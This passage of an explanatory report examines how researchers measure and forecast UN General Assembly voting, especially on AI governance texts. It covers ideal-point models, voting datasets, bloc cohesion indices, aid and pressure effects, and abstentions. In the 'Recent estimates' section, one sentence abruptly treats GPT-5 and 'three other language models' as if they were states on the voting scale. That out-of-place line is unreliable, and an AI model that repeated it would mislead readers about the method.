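Researchers know only the votes and have to estimate everything else from them. A yes vote on the first resolution is 14 times as likely from a state at −1 as from a state at +2 (0.93 against 0.07). On the second resolution, it is only 1.6 times as likely. The model combines this kind of evidence across all states and resolutions. When states that usually vote together split from the rest on a new resolution, the model estimates a high discrimination for that resolution and gives the vote more weight in estimating the other states' positions.

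Researchers cannot solve for these numbers directly because each estimate depends on the others, so they use a sampling program that starts with rough values and repeatedly redraws each parameter given the current values of the rest. They discard the early draws and treat the remaining ones as plausible values. The average of a state's remaining draws is its ideal point, and their spread shows the uncertainty. To reproduce the 2017 estimates, Chupilkin discarded the first 20,000 rounds and kept every twentieth of the next 20,000.

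The votes alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every ideal point and adjusting the cutpoints to match would not change any probability. Chupilkin standardizes each set of draws to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a state at +2 is two standard deviations above the mean.

### Making different years comparable

If researchers estimated each year separately, each year would have its own scale. A state could then move from +1 to +1.5 either because it changed its policy or because a different mix of resolutions came to a vote. The model deals with this in two ways.

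It first links each state's position to its position the year before. A common way to write such a link is

θ in year t ~ Normal(θ in year t − 1, τ²)

Before looking at the new votes, researchers assume that a state will probably be near last year's position, and τ (tau) sets how far they expect it to move. This starting assumption, called a prior, is especially useful for small delegations that miss many votes. However, setting τ too small makes a sudden change of policy look like a slow drift, and setting it too large can make a few odd votes look like a change of policy.

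The second link comes from resolutions that return with nearly the same wording. Bailey and colleagues matched 799 pairs of these, and the model gives both resolutions in a pair the same discrimination and cutpoints. Suppose 150 states repeat last year's votes on such a text and one state switches from yes to no. Since the resolution hasn't changed, either the state's position has changed or the switch was noise. If the state switches on several repeated texts, noise is an unlikely explanation.

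The method depends on the texts being the same. The autonomous weapons resolutions have the same subject every year, but their content changed between 2023 and 2025. If a researcher treated them as one repeated text, a government that objected only to the new paragraphs would appear to have changed its general outlook. Chupilkin matched 1,360 resolutions to others automatically and says nobody has checked these matches by hand as carefully as the original ones.

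### What the scale captures

According to Bailey and colleagues, the scale reflects states' positions toward the US-led liberal order. In their tests, the ideal points correlated strongly with other measures of liberalism. Compared with earlier measures, they reacted less to shifts in the agenda and better separated real changes in foreign policy from noise. The choice of measure affects research on other questions, including whether democracies are less likely to fight each other.

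The estimates also fit some well-known history, which is a minimum test for trusting them on smaller changes. Game Theory 101's *Ideology in the United Nations General Assembly* shows the United States and the Soviet Union at opposite ends during the Cold War, and Russia between New Zealand and Japan by 1992. Russia has since moved away again.

Using the original data and nearly the same set-up, Chupilkin closely reproduced the published country estimates. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.987 and differ by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The method therefore gives stable results from the same votes, but "support for the liberal order" may still be the wrong name for what those votes have in common.

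That name became somewhat less accurate in 2025. Many of the votes the United States changed that year were on arms control, development aid and human rights. It also voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against naming Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. Voeten reports that the model still placed the United States much farther from almost every other state than before, with Israel and Argentina its closest followers. The positive end of the scale seems to measure similarity to American voting, which was a better proxy for support for a liberal order when American governments voted for one.

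### Recent estimates

Chupilkin's figures imply that the United States averaged about +2.24 on the standardized scale over 2001–2025. This is the sum of GPT-5's average position (−0.17) and its average distance from the United States (2.41). The same calculation gives the same result for each of the other three language models.

Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025), in *Fragmentation?*, a research note from the US Federal Reserve, used ideal points to compare countries with the two largest powers. Data published with the note by the Federal Reserve fix China at −1 and the United States at +1:

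| State | 2021, all votes | 2023, all votes | 2021, economic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Brazil | −0.74 | −0.65 | −0.93 |
| India | −0.89 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| Russia | −0.74 | −0.91 | −0.43 |
| China | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In 2023, France's voting position was about 73 percent of the way from China's to that of the United States. Brazil and India were much closer to China. These positions match the wider pattern in NCAER's *'Connector' countries in a geoeconomically fragmented world*, where most emerging economies vote much like China and most advanced economies lie between the two powers but nearer the United States.

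These scores need care because they are relative. *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation*, a related article, describes a score for each country's relative alignment between the United States and China. If such a score compares a country's distance from the United States with its distance from China, it can't go below −1, and it rises back toward zero for countries on the far side of China. This would explain why Cuba scored −0.52 and Iran −0.48 in 2021, which would otherwise suggest that both were closer than Brazil to the United States. Russia's −0.74 in 2021 might put it on either side of China, so the change to −0.91 in 2023 doesn't show which way Russia moved.

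The fixed endpoints create the same problem that agreement scores have. France's score rose from 0.28 to 0.47 in two years, but France may have moved toward the United States, the United States may have moved toward France, or China may have moved away from both. The standardized ideal points, together with a government's votes on repeated resolutions, are a better way to tell whether that government has changed its position.

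### One scale for many issues

The last column of the table shows the effect of using only economic resolutions. The effect is also large for some countries outside the table. On all votes in 2021, Austria scored −0.31 and France 0.28, a gap of 0.59. On economic votes the gap doubled to 1.18, although both countries belong to the European Union. Some of this increase may come from a change in how far apart China and the United States are on economic questions, because those two countries define the scale in each column. But a government's overall position is an unreliable guide to its position on a single subject.

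One response is to add a second dimension. In Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, the creators of the one-dimensional model examined whether Assembly votes contain one. In a model of this kind, each state has two ideal points and each resolution has two discriminations:

Z = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + ε

Suppose two states are both at 0 on the first dimension, but one is at +1 and the other at −1 on the second. A model with only the first dimension would give them the same probabilities on every resolution. A model with both would give them clearly different probabilities on a resolution with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. A second dimension can also help when states at opposite ends of the first vote together against the middle, because on a single scale the probability of a yes vote can only rise or only fall from one end to the other.

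A second dimension makes the model more flexible, but each position is less certain because the model has to estimate twice as many from the same votes. The axes also have no natural direction. A researcher could rotate the whole map by 45 degrees, adjust the discriminations to match, and predict exactly the same votes. Researchers therefore have to decide what each axis means and keep that meaning the same as agendas change over decades.

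A simpler approach is to estimate positions separately for each subject. *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions*, a dataset covering the 49th to 79th sessions up to January 2025, sorts resolutions into issue categories for this purpose. But a narrow subject may have only a few contested votes each year. An estimate for AI alone would rest on a handful of resolutions, several of them nearly unanimous.

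*A network approach to measuring state preferences*, by Gallop and Minhas, starts with the relations between states. It argues that agreement scores and ideal points both neglect patterns that involve more than two states. For example, if A usually votes with B, and B usually votes with C, this may provide information about A and C that comparing only A and C would miss.

*A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Model* (2018) applies a network model to Assembly voting. The additive part measures how much each state tends to agree with all the others, which helps account for states that almost always vote yes. The multiplicative part gives each state a position in a hidden two-dimensional space. States with similar positions agree more than their general tendencies would suggest. The model also includes geographic distance, trade and differences in political system, and the effects of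 these factors changed a great deal over time. In several periods, including 1990–1995 and 2005–2010, states with similar political systems did not agree more often. The fact that two states are democracies is therefore weak evidence that they will vote together on AI.

Information from outside the Assembly can also change which group a state appears to belong to. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) groups states using their votes and other data. The Gulf states vote much like China, and their ideal points are near the anti-American end. In parts of the late 1990s, however, the method moves them closer to the group around the United States, which the paper attributes to growing strategic and security ties. This may describe their alliances better, but it doesn't necessarily predict their votes better, because they still voted much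 like China.

### Resolutions without votes

Resolutions that passed by consensus provide little information about a state's position under any of these methods. A metadata file from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024), the UN's library, lists 20,761 Assembly resolutions up to December 2025. Chupilkin found 5,620 adopted resolutions with recorded votes in the regular sessions over the same period, about 27 percent of that total. Of those, 65 don't help compare states because every state that took part voted the same way.

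Recorded votes over-represent disagreement, so a model based only on them will exaggerate how divided states are. According to Fjelstul and colleagues, Häge and Hug found in 2016 that including consensus decisions could substantially change measures of similarity between states. But counting every consensus text as a yes from every state would hide their reservations and understate their divisions.

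For AI governance, this gap covers every text before February 2026, and an ideal-point model learns nothing from any of them.

Co-sponsorship can fill part of the gap. Researchers can apply the same kind of model to the lists of states that put their names to a draft, whether or not it later goes to a vote. Because a state either co-sponsors or doesn't, the model needs only one cutpoint:

P(co-sponsor) = Φ(βθ − c)

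The co-sponsor list for the US-led AI resolution of March 2024 separates the 123 member states that co-sponsored it from the 70 that could have but didn't. Co-sponsorship can also separate strong supporters from other states when nearly everyone votes yes, as on military AI in 2025.

Co-sponsorship is an imperfect measure of a state's position because a government that doesn't co-sponsor may dislike the text, care little about the subject, have too few staff to follow the negotiations or habitually avoid co-sponsoring. If most of the missing names belong to small missions, the model's estimates may reflect a lack of staff rather than a policy position. Including each state's usual rate of co-sponsorship in the model would reduce this problem but not remove it. Governments may also co-sponsor a friendly state's draft as a favor or to get something in return.

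Speeches could also be used to estimate a state's position. Bailey, Lee and Voeten's *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* presents a model for the Security Council, where few votes are contested. The same approach would suit the Assembly's AI texts, because explanations of vote often contain objections that the votes do not show. The estimates would need careful checking, since diplomats who support the same wording can describe it in very different terms.

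### The voting datasets

The UN's own voting data are the easiest to obtain. The voting file from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024) holds 916,554 individual votes on adopted resolutions from the first session to September 2025. It omits votes on single paragraphs and on failed drafts.

For a long time, most academic work used a different collection that several generations of scholars built, most recently under Voeten. It includes some paragraph votes, amendments and failed drafts, but Fjelstul and colleagues found large gaps in the May 2021 version. It had 30 recorded votes on paragraphs over roughly two decades from the late 1970s, while they found 311. Over the whole period, it had 100 failed resolutions, compared with 212 in their data. They also found 904 mistaken individual votes in the older sources for the first 48 sessions. In 25 cases, those sources had swapped East and West Germany.

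Their replacement is the most complete source. *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset*, by Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby, accompanies their 2025 article and describes the current version, which covers 1946 to 2023 and contains more than 22,000 decisions and 1.2 million individual votes. Besides final votes on resolutions, the dataset includes amendments, procedural motions, separate votes on paragraphs, failed drafts and texts adopted without a vote. For recent decades, a program extracts the decisions from the official meeting records, and the team checks final votes against the UN library's data. For the earliest sessions, the team combined older datasets with hand coding. Users can trace each decision to the record of the meeting where it was made.

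The database covers only plenary votes, so it leaves out the First Committee's paragraph votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and on nuclear command in 2025. This is a serious gap for studying AI votes, and anyone who wants to include these has to add them from the committee's own records.

Most of the raw votes behind Voeten's recent ideal points come from this database. One version of the ideal points uses only final votes, and the other uses all votes, including those on amendments and paragraphs. The two correlate at about 0.98. The all-votes version uses more information, but it can give too much weight to one conflict in a year with dozens of votes on it.

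Better data change states' estimated positions but hardly change their order. In the supplement to their 2025 article, Fjelstul and colleagues ran the 2017 model's code on their own voting data and compared the results with the published ideal points, session by session. The correlations were close to 1 throughout, but the two sets of estimates were not on the same scale. In the first session, a state at 0 in the published estimates would be at about −1.08 in the new ones. By the 74th session, the difference was 0.12.

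Small differences like this can alter a conclusion about change over time. Mosler and Potrafke found in 2020 that the distance between the United States and other Western countries grew under President Trump, with an estimated effect of 0.141. With the new ideal points, the estimate fell to 0.050 and was only weakly significant. A study of World Bank loans linked a borrower's distance from the United States to the number of conditions on its loans. In the simplest version, the estimate fell from 0.117 to 0.057 with the new data and became much less certain.

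The new estimates also have a problem. Fjelstul and colleagues report that their sampling runs for the World Bank analysis showed no sign of convergence, meaning the program had not settled on a stable answer, so their results may differ from the older ones partly because of the sampling. Chupilkin also reports uneven convergence, with 87 percent of the discrimination estimates passing a standard check. For forecasting, the order of states on the scale is more dependable than the exact distances between them. A shift of a tenth of a point from one year to the next is too small to treat as a change of policy without checking the votes behind it.

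## Voting blocs and outside pressure

An ideal point describes a single government, but many governments decide their votes together. If 50 states vote as a bloc, a forecast of the bloc's vote will be right or wrong for all 50. The reason they vote together also matters, because blocs based on shared interests usually last longer than those based on promises of aid.

### Measuring cohesion

A cohesion index turns a group's votes on one resolution into a single number. Draguljić and Anspach (2025), in *Southern Solidarity*, use this one for the Group of 77 (G77):

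C = |p − 0.5| × 2 × 100

p is the share of the group that votes yes, and abstentions count as "no" votes. C is 100 when all members vote yes or none do, and 0 when exactly half do.

If eight states in a group of ten vote yes and two abstain, p is 0.8 and C is 60. If five vote yes and five abstain, C is 0. Leaving out abstentions would give both votes a score of 100. Draguljić and Anspach count abstentions as opposition because states often abstain on texts they dislike to keep up an appearance of solidarity.

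Another common measure, the agreement index, treats yes, no and abstain as three separate camps. If M is the size of the largest camp and T is the number of members voting, then:

A = (M − ½(T − M)) / T

The same two votes score 0.70 and 0.25, and an even three-way split scores 0. Neither index measures how far apart the camps are, so eight yes votes and two abstentions get the same score as eight yes votes and two no votes.

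A group can score high on C without being a bloc. When 90 percent of the Assembly votes yes, a set of states picked at random will score about 80. The useful comparison is between the group and the Assembly as a whole.

### Finding blocs in the vote matrix

Researchers can also look for blocs without starting from a list of groups. They put the votes in a matrix, with a row for each state and a column for each resolution, then calculate how often each pair of states votes the same way.

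The choice of similarity score affects the result, as an example in Beauguitte (2014), in *European Union Cohesiveness at the UNGA*, shows:

| State | Resolution 1 | Resolution 2 | Resolution 3 | Resolution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstain |
| B | Yes | No | No | Abstain |
| C | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Every pair votes the same way on two of the four resolutions, so every pair scores 0.5, even though A and B vote in direct opposition on the other two and C's position is between theirs. The squared-difference score in the previous section distinguishes these pairs, giving 0.5 for A and B and 0.875 for C with either of them.

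Beauguitte grouped the states with a procedure called CONCOR. It correlates the states' similarity profiles, then correlates the results with each other, and repeats this until every value is close to +1 or −1. This splits the states into two groups, and running it again within each group gives four. In 1987–88 the main split was between a northern group and a group of southern and eastern states. By 2009–10 eastern Europe had joined the northern group, Türkiye was moving toward it, and little else had changed.

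Beauguitte also drew networks that linked only the 5 percent of pairs of states with the most similar votes. In 1985 the largest network that included European Community members had five states. In 2005 it had 36, with three-quarters of all possible links between them. Norway, Iceland and New Zealand often belonged to these networks, while France and the United Kingdom stayed outside, mainly because of their votes on nuclear weapons. The votes therefore suggest a wide Western group whose membership differs from that of the European Union (EU).

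Clusters also depend on the agenda and on which states the researcher includes. The Israeli–Palestinian conflict accounted for more than a third of the votes in each session that Beauguitte studied, so the clusters partly reflect views on that conflict. Beauguitte removed states that missed 30 percent or more of the votes, because they would otherwise have formed a "bloc" that had only their absences in common. Excluding them is sensible, but it leaves out many of the small delegations whose votes are hardest to forecast.

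### How united the main groups are

Beauguitte's figures for average agreement within each group, in percent, allow a comparison with the whole Assembly:

| Group | 1985–86 | 1990–91 | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community / EU | 71 | 66 | 89 | 93 | 93 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 85 | 96 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Arab League | 85 | 94 | 84 | 86 | 92 |
| Rio Group (Latin America) | — | 71 | 85 | 87 | 85 |
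| Whole Assembly | 65 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 68 |

In 1990–91 the European Community was slightly less united in its voting than the Assembly as a whole. Five years later it was much more united than the Assembly, and it remained so as it grew from 15 members to 25. *Reassessing the European Union in the United Nations General Assembly* compares the EU with bodies such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and finds that only the EU becomes more cohesive when a vote is contested.

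EU members vote together much more on some subjects than on others. *Does CFSP co-ordination foster convergence?* (2025) examines EU votes on nuclear weapons from 1979 to 2022 and finds that decades of foreign policy coordination hardly brought members closer together. FIIA's *Double standards on Palestine or pressure on Israel* (2024) reports that EU members split into three camps over a September 2024 resolution on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. A forecaster who uses the EU's overall score of 93 for a vote on AI weapons would expect too much unity.

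The G77 is far larger and more varied. *The endurance of the G77 in international relations* (Lees, 2023) cites data by the political scientist Diana Panke showing that the group's members voted together more than 75 percent of the time between 1999 and 2010. In some sessions the G77 was more united than the African Union, which is smaller and less varied. Draguljić and Anspach find that the G77's cohesion was lowest in the 1960s, rose until the 1980s and has since stayed almost level, even as the gap between its rich and poor members widened.

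They also used about 352,000 individual votes from 1965 to 2022 to estimate what makes a member vote with the G77 majority. Richer members were slightly more likely to do so. An income one standard deviation higher raised the odds by about 12 percent overall, 23 percent on nuclear weapons and 35 percent on Palestine.

The main exceptions were Brazil, South Africa, India and China. Their odds of voting with the majority were about half those of otherwise similar members overall, about a sixth on arms control, and about a tenth on nuclear weapons. Draguljić and Anspach suggest that China and India may be protecting their status as nuclear powers. This pattern matters for AI because two of the three families of AI texts go through the First Committee.

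There is less evidence on the African Group. Beauguitte left it out because too many African states missed too many votes. Draguljić and Anspach, however, estimate that African members were the most loyal in the G77. Other things equal, their odds of voting with the majority were about 1.8 times those of members in the Americas.

Accounts conflict on how united the Non-Aligned Movement has been. According to the Inter Press Service recollection quoted earlier, its members rarely broke ranks in the 1970s and 1980s. Panke, writing about more recent votes, lists the movement and the G77 among large groups whose members often struggle to agree on a position. Both accounts could be right, since they cover different periods.

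All these figures probably overstate unity, because a group can keep its divisions from reaching a vote. Three former G77 officials, all from the same delegation, told Draguljić and Anspach that the group now takes much longer to agree and often settles on weak wording. One called deciding by consensus among 134 countries "suicide". This is a narrow sample, but any group that negotiates its drafts in private may vote unanimously for a vague text after months of disagreement.

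### Three reasons for voting together

Some states vote alike because they want the same things. Lees argues that G77 members share an outlook that grew out of colonial rule and a weak position in the world economy. In votes from 1970 to 2015, G77 membership helped explain states' positions even after Lees controlled for how democratic and liberal they were. Democracies such as Brazil also often voted against the United States, so a dislike of liberal government cannot fully explain those votes.

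Group discipline also keeps members together. G77 officials said that states support each other's priorities and expect the same in return. A small state has little influence alone, so it gains from keeping the group intact. According to the interviews, even large members gave up national positions to preserve agreement.

A powerful state can also offer rewards or make threats. Fathulla Jameel, a former foreign minister of the Maldives, told Inter Press Service about a rich Asian donor that agreed to pay for an entire infrastructure project. In return, the donor wanted the Maldives' vote at the UN on issues that didn't affect the islands' national interest.

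The three causes should produce different voting patterns. Shared interests should produce agreement on particular subjects, even between states in different groups. Discipline should show up in votes where a member has little at stake. Pressure should have the most effect on states that depend on the country applying it, and in votes that country cares about. In practice the patterns overlap. A poor state that votes with its main donor may agree with it, owe it a favor or fear losing aid.

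### American aid

The United States has openly linked aid to votes. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the US aid agency to consider how governments vote on issues important to the United States. For 2008, the US State Department's *General Assembly* chapter lists 13 of the 97 plenary votes as being on such issues.

Heavy US lobbying did not guarantee results. A resolution on the US embargo of Cuba passed by 185 to 3, with only Israel and Palau joining the United States in voting against it. The department also said it actively lobbied governments to stop supporting a UN committee on Palestinian rights, but the resolution on the committee passed by 107 to 8, with 57 abstentions. The United States did win a vote on human rights in Iran, by 69 to 54 with 57 abstentions, but many governments had their own reasons to vote that way.

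Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, tested whether aid changes votes, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They measured how often each country voted with the United States, and separated aid by type because they thought a government would give more in return for money it could spend freely than for a donor's road or school project.

The results fit that idea. A rise of ten percentage points in US program aid, which is not tied to a specific project, went with a rise of 0.2 in voting agreement, measured as a fraction of all votes. A one-point improvement on a seven-point democracy scale went with a rise of only 0.008. General budget support, the most flexible kind of aid, had a somewhat larger effect than program aid. Untied grants, which the recipient can spend on goods from any country, had an effect of 0.3. The effects of budget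 support and untied grants more than doubled on votes that the State Department called important. Aid from the other G7 countries showed no comparable pattern.

Aid and votes may be linked because donors reward friendly governments, rather than because aid changes votes. Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, so a long friendship with Washington cannot explain their result. The election of a pro-American government still could, because the country might receive more aid and change its votes in the same year.

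To deal with this, they used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden as an instrument, meaning a stand-in for the part of US aid that has nothing to do with votes. These four donors give mainly according to need, so if US aid rises with theirs, the cause is probably the recipient's poverty rather than its loyalty. But the method works only if the four countries' aid helps predict US aid, and the working paper reports that it did not do so significantly. A second method, which uses earlier values of the data as instruments, gave similar results. The evidence for an effect is fairly good, but the estimate of its exact size is much less reliable.

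Other researchers have modeled the exchange as a game. A government first votes with or against the United States on an important resolution, and the United States then cuts that government's aid, raises it or leaves it unchanged. The government knows this when it votes, so its choice depends partly on whether it believes the threat of a cut.

Democracies supported the American position on important votes 41 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for other states. The model attributes this gap to US pressure rather than to agreement among democracies. It estimates that without pressure, democracies would oppose the United States more often than autocracies, because American policy is unpopular with many of their voters. They comply more because US threats and rewards are more believable when aimed at them. Washington is reluctant to cut aid to an autocrat whose help it needs, as with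 Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, and rewarding an autocrat is awkward at home.

The estimates indicate that aid has some influence on votes, provided the game represents how governments decide reasonably accurately. The important resolutions in the data all passed comfortably. The votes the United States gained could not change the outcome, so it was paying to look less isolated.

*Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) notes that Hayward Alker had already found links in 1964 between US aid and votes on some questions, including whether to admit Communist China. For the Security Council, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, find that the United States rewards votes from allies with more American aid and votes from less friendly states with loans from the International Monetary Fund. A study that looked only at American aid would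 miss the rewards to less friendly states.

### Chinese influence

China has a large economic presence in many G77 countries. The G77 lists China as a member, but China does not consider itself one, which is why statements come from "the Group of 77 and China". China can speak alongside the group without being bound by the group's positions.

One official told Draguljić and Anspach that most members listen "very carefully" to China because of its leverage in bilateral relations. Another accused China of using the group to gather support for its own disputes with the West. Their article also cites a German study in which delegates said that China, a major creditor, had blocked smaller states' proposals on debt. In that case Chinese influence shaped what the group asked for, which a record of final votes would not show.

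Voting data alone cannot distinguish this leverage from agreement. Between 1991 and 2020, members of the G77, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS were more likely than other states to vote with China and Russia, which both belong to the latter two groups. But governments choose to join such groups, and many agreed with China long before it became a major lender. Chinese loans, like American aid, may reward friendly governments rather than change their votes.

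### What moved votes on Ukraine

Votes on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for which both sides campaigned hard, give more recent evidence. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (Wessel and Deen, 2026), a report from the Dutch institute Clingendael, examines 11 pro-Ukrainian resolutions. Yes votes fell from 141 in March 2022 to 79 in December 2025, when 16 states voted no, 73 abstained and 25 were absent.

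The first of these two votes was on a text condemning the invasion, and the last was on a text about human rights in occupied territory. Content clearly mattered, since resolutions on reparations and on suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council won less support than a more general text from the same months. But Wessel and Deen find that support declined even when they exclude the more controversial resolutions, with the largest drop between February 2023 and July 2024.

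Wessel and Deen sorted states into nine categories by voting record. The "US followers" are the most useful category for studying pressure, because they had supported Ukraine until the United States turned against a Ukrainian text in February 2025. Hungary, Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted no with Washington, and many more states abstained. The Associated Press article *UN rejects US resolution urging end Ukraine war without noting Russian aggression* reports that European governments amended the rival American text so heavily that the United States abstained on it. Wessel and Deen could not tell whether the followers had yielded to pressure, agreed with Washington or wanted to avoid choosing between two friendly countries.

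Russia has followers too. Belarus, Eritrea, Mali, Nicaragua and North Korea always or almost always voted with it. Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Niger and Sudan mostly abstained at first and later began voting no.

Wessel and Deen drew on published research and talks with regional experts to explain why governments held back from supporting Ukraine. Memories of colonial rule made some receptive to Russia's account of a threatening West. Others had practical reasons. Russia and Belarus supplied 41 percent of the world's traded potash, a fertilizer, in 2020, and Russia sells weapons to countries including Algeria, India and Vietnam. The West had also criticized Ethiopia's conduct in a civil war, while Russia supplied arms. Wessel and Deen conclude that the mix of reasons differs from country to country, so a single "Global South" variable is a poor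 forecasting tool.

Some of these causes should apply to AI votes more than others. Dependence on Russian fertilizer gives a government a reason not to anger Russia over Ukraine, but little reason to oppose talks on autonomous weapons. Close military and political ties with Russia might be a reason to oppose them. Of the 11 states in the two pro-Russian categories, four voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons in the 2023 committee vote, and four did in the 2025 plenary vote. Only Belarus and North Korea did so both times. The categories help identify likely dissenters, although fewer than half of the states in them dissented in each vote.

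### The shipping emissions vote

In April 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a plan to set fuel standards for large ships and charge them for excess emissions. The vote was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. The plan would have been binding, unlike an Assembly resolution, because it would have amended an existing treaty.

Before the International Maritime Organization met in October 2025 to consider adopting its Net-Zero Framework for shipping emissions, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials. On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, and delayed the decision until late 2026. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained although the EU supported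 the plan.

The opponents only had to postpone the plan, which took a simple majority, while adoption needed two-thirds. A nervous government could vote for delay without renouncing its earlier support. Threats only partly explain the result, since oil exporters had opposed the plan from the start and some shipping nations had doubts about its cost. Still, the plan's supporters led by 47 votes in April and lost by eight six months later on whether to go ahead, so a forecast based on the April vote would have been badly wrong.

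### Group positions on AI

The G77 and the EU have both taken common positions on AI governance. Iraq presented the G77's position in August 2025, and Ireland presented the EU's position against the Russian draft of November 2026.

The G77 did not vote as a bloc on the Russian draft, although the text included a promise of wider access to AI for developing countries. The group has 134 members, the draft received 79 yes votes, and ten of the UN's 193 members took no part. More than 40 G77 members must therefore have voted no or abstained, including Paraguay, which voted no, and Zambia, which abstained. G77 members had agreed on a general aim in 2025 but split over a contested text a year later.

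The cohesion index shows more clearly how united the EU is on military questions. The table below assumes that a member voted yes unless the record shows that it voted no or abstained.

| Vote | EU: yes-no-abstain | EU cohesion (C) | All voting states (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, plenary 2024 | 22-0-5 | 63 | 80 |
| Autonomous weapons, plenary 2025 | 26-0-1 | 93 | 85 |
| Military AI, plenary 2025 | 27-0-0 | 100 | 89 |
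| AI in nuclear command, committee 2025 | 4-1-22 | 70 | 38 |

Five EU members abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, leaving the EU less united than the world as a whole. All five lie on or near Russia's western border, as does Ukraine, which also abstained. A shared worry about defense is a more plausible explanation than membership in any formal group, because the vote divided EU members and Ukraine is outside the EU.

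NATO membership explains the vote on nuclear command better than EU membership does. None of NATO's 32 members voted yes, which gives the alliance a C of 100, compared with 70 for the EU. For AI texts that touch on nuclear weapons, a forecaster should look at NATO membership first.

African states were also close to unanimous. In the votes on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command described earlier, no more than two African states voted no or abstained on any text as a whole. On the first two subjects, this is weak evidence of bloc voting because nearly every state voted yes. On nuclear command, almost a third of the states voting withheld support, but only Burundi and the Central African Republic opposed the text and no African state abstained. African governments have long backed a nuclear-weapon-free zone on their continent, so a shared interest could explain these votes without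 any group discipline.

### Pressure on AI votes

No threat or offer of aid tied to an AI vote appears in the accounts of the votes discussed here. This is weak evidence that none was made, because governments usually apply pressure in private. A threat would not show up in the United Nations list of First Committee results either, since the list records sponsors, votes and voting intentions.

When the United States began voting against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, few states changed their votes with it. Israel went from abstaining to voting no, and Argentina abstained. Hungary, the Marshall Islands and Palau, which had voted with the United States on Ukraine that February, neither opposed the text nor abstained on it. The number of yes votes in plenary fell by only two. The votes are only a rough check on outside pressure, but they suggest that the United States either did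 not press other governments hard or had little effect when it did.

The shipping plan would have cost companies money and bound the states that joined. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have so far asked for reports and talks, so a powerful opponent has less reason to pressure other states. It would have more reason if a draft opened treaty negotiations or restricted a weapon already on sale, and the governments most exposed to pressure might then change their votes.

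## What abstentions and absences signal

A government under pressure from two sides can abstain instead of voting yes or no, or its delegates can leave the room. Neither counts as a vote cast, but the two often have different causes. An abstention can mean anything from mild opposition to a complaint about one person on a list.

### How an abstention counts

The Second Committee approved the Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the draft passed with 58 percent of the 136 yes and no votes. It would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

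If Y is the number of yes votes and N the number of no votes, a draft needs Y − N to be above zero for a simple majority, and Y − 2N to be at least zero for a two-thirds majority. A state that moves from yes to abstain lowers both figures by 1. A state that moves from abstain to no lowers the first by 1 and the second by 2. Switching from yes to abstain therefore reduces the margin half as much as switching from yes to no under a simple majority rule, and a third as much under a two-thirds rule.

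For the Russian draft, Y − 2N is −35. Its sponsors could close that gap by persuading 35 of the 47 abstainers to vote yes, 18 opponents to abstain, or 12 opponents to vote yes. These calculations matter more when states adopt a treaty than when they pass an ordinary resolution.

The number of abstentions is a poor measure of how divided a vote was. According to EconoTimes, a draft on international trade at the same meeting also drew 47 abstentions, but it passed by 134 votes to 3, or 98 percent of the votes cast.

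### Why a state might abstain

An abstention is usually read as a mild no. This reading is strongest when the state also votes against parts of the text and objects to its content. In 2025, for example, Iran voted against two operative paragraphs of a text on military AI and then abstained on the text as a whole.

Some governments abstain because they don't care. An indifferent government is unlikely to explain its vote or ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, and its position may change from year to year even when the wording doesn't. Silence alone is weak evidence of indifference, though, because a government with something to hide will also keep quiet.

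A government caught between two partners can be expected to abstain when they disagree and vote normally when they agree, whatever the text is about. Detecting this pattern requires a long voting record and, ideally, a similar government with only one of the two partners for comparison.

Delegates also sometimes lack instructions. This is most likely after a surprise vote or a late amendment, and the same state will probably vote differently in plenary a few weeks later, once its capital has decided. IPS's *Where do UN Diplomats Hide During Politically-Sensitive Voting?* (2021) lists missing instructions and fear of Western donors among the reasons delegates leave their seats. The Sri Lankan instruction mentioned earlier, to watch Yugoslavia and India, ended with advice to follow both ambassadors to the toilet if they left.

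Finally, a government may support the aim of a text but not its sponsor or the forum it would use. Votes on single paragraphs, or on a similar text from another sponsor, can reveal this. In 2023, for example, South Africa abstained on the paragraph asking the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons because it wanted to protect the work of the CCW's expert group, but it voted for the resolution as a whole.

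A state's reasons for abstaining or being absent can overlap, and its delegation may give the most polite one. An explanation of vote is good evidence only if it fits how the state voted on other texts.

### Is an abstention halfway to a no?

The agreement score described earlier codes an abstention as exactly halfway between yes and no. The ideal-point model assumes only that it lies somewhere between them. The vote on AI in nuclear command allows a simple test of both assumptions:

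| Group, committee vote 2025 | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| NATO members without them | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| All other states that voted | 115 | 12 | 2 |

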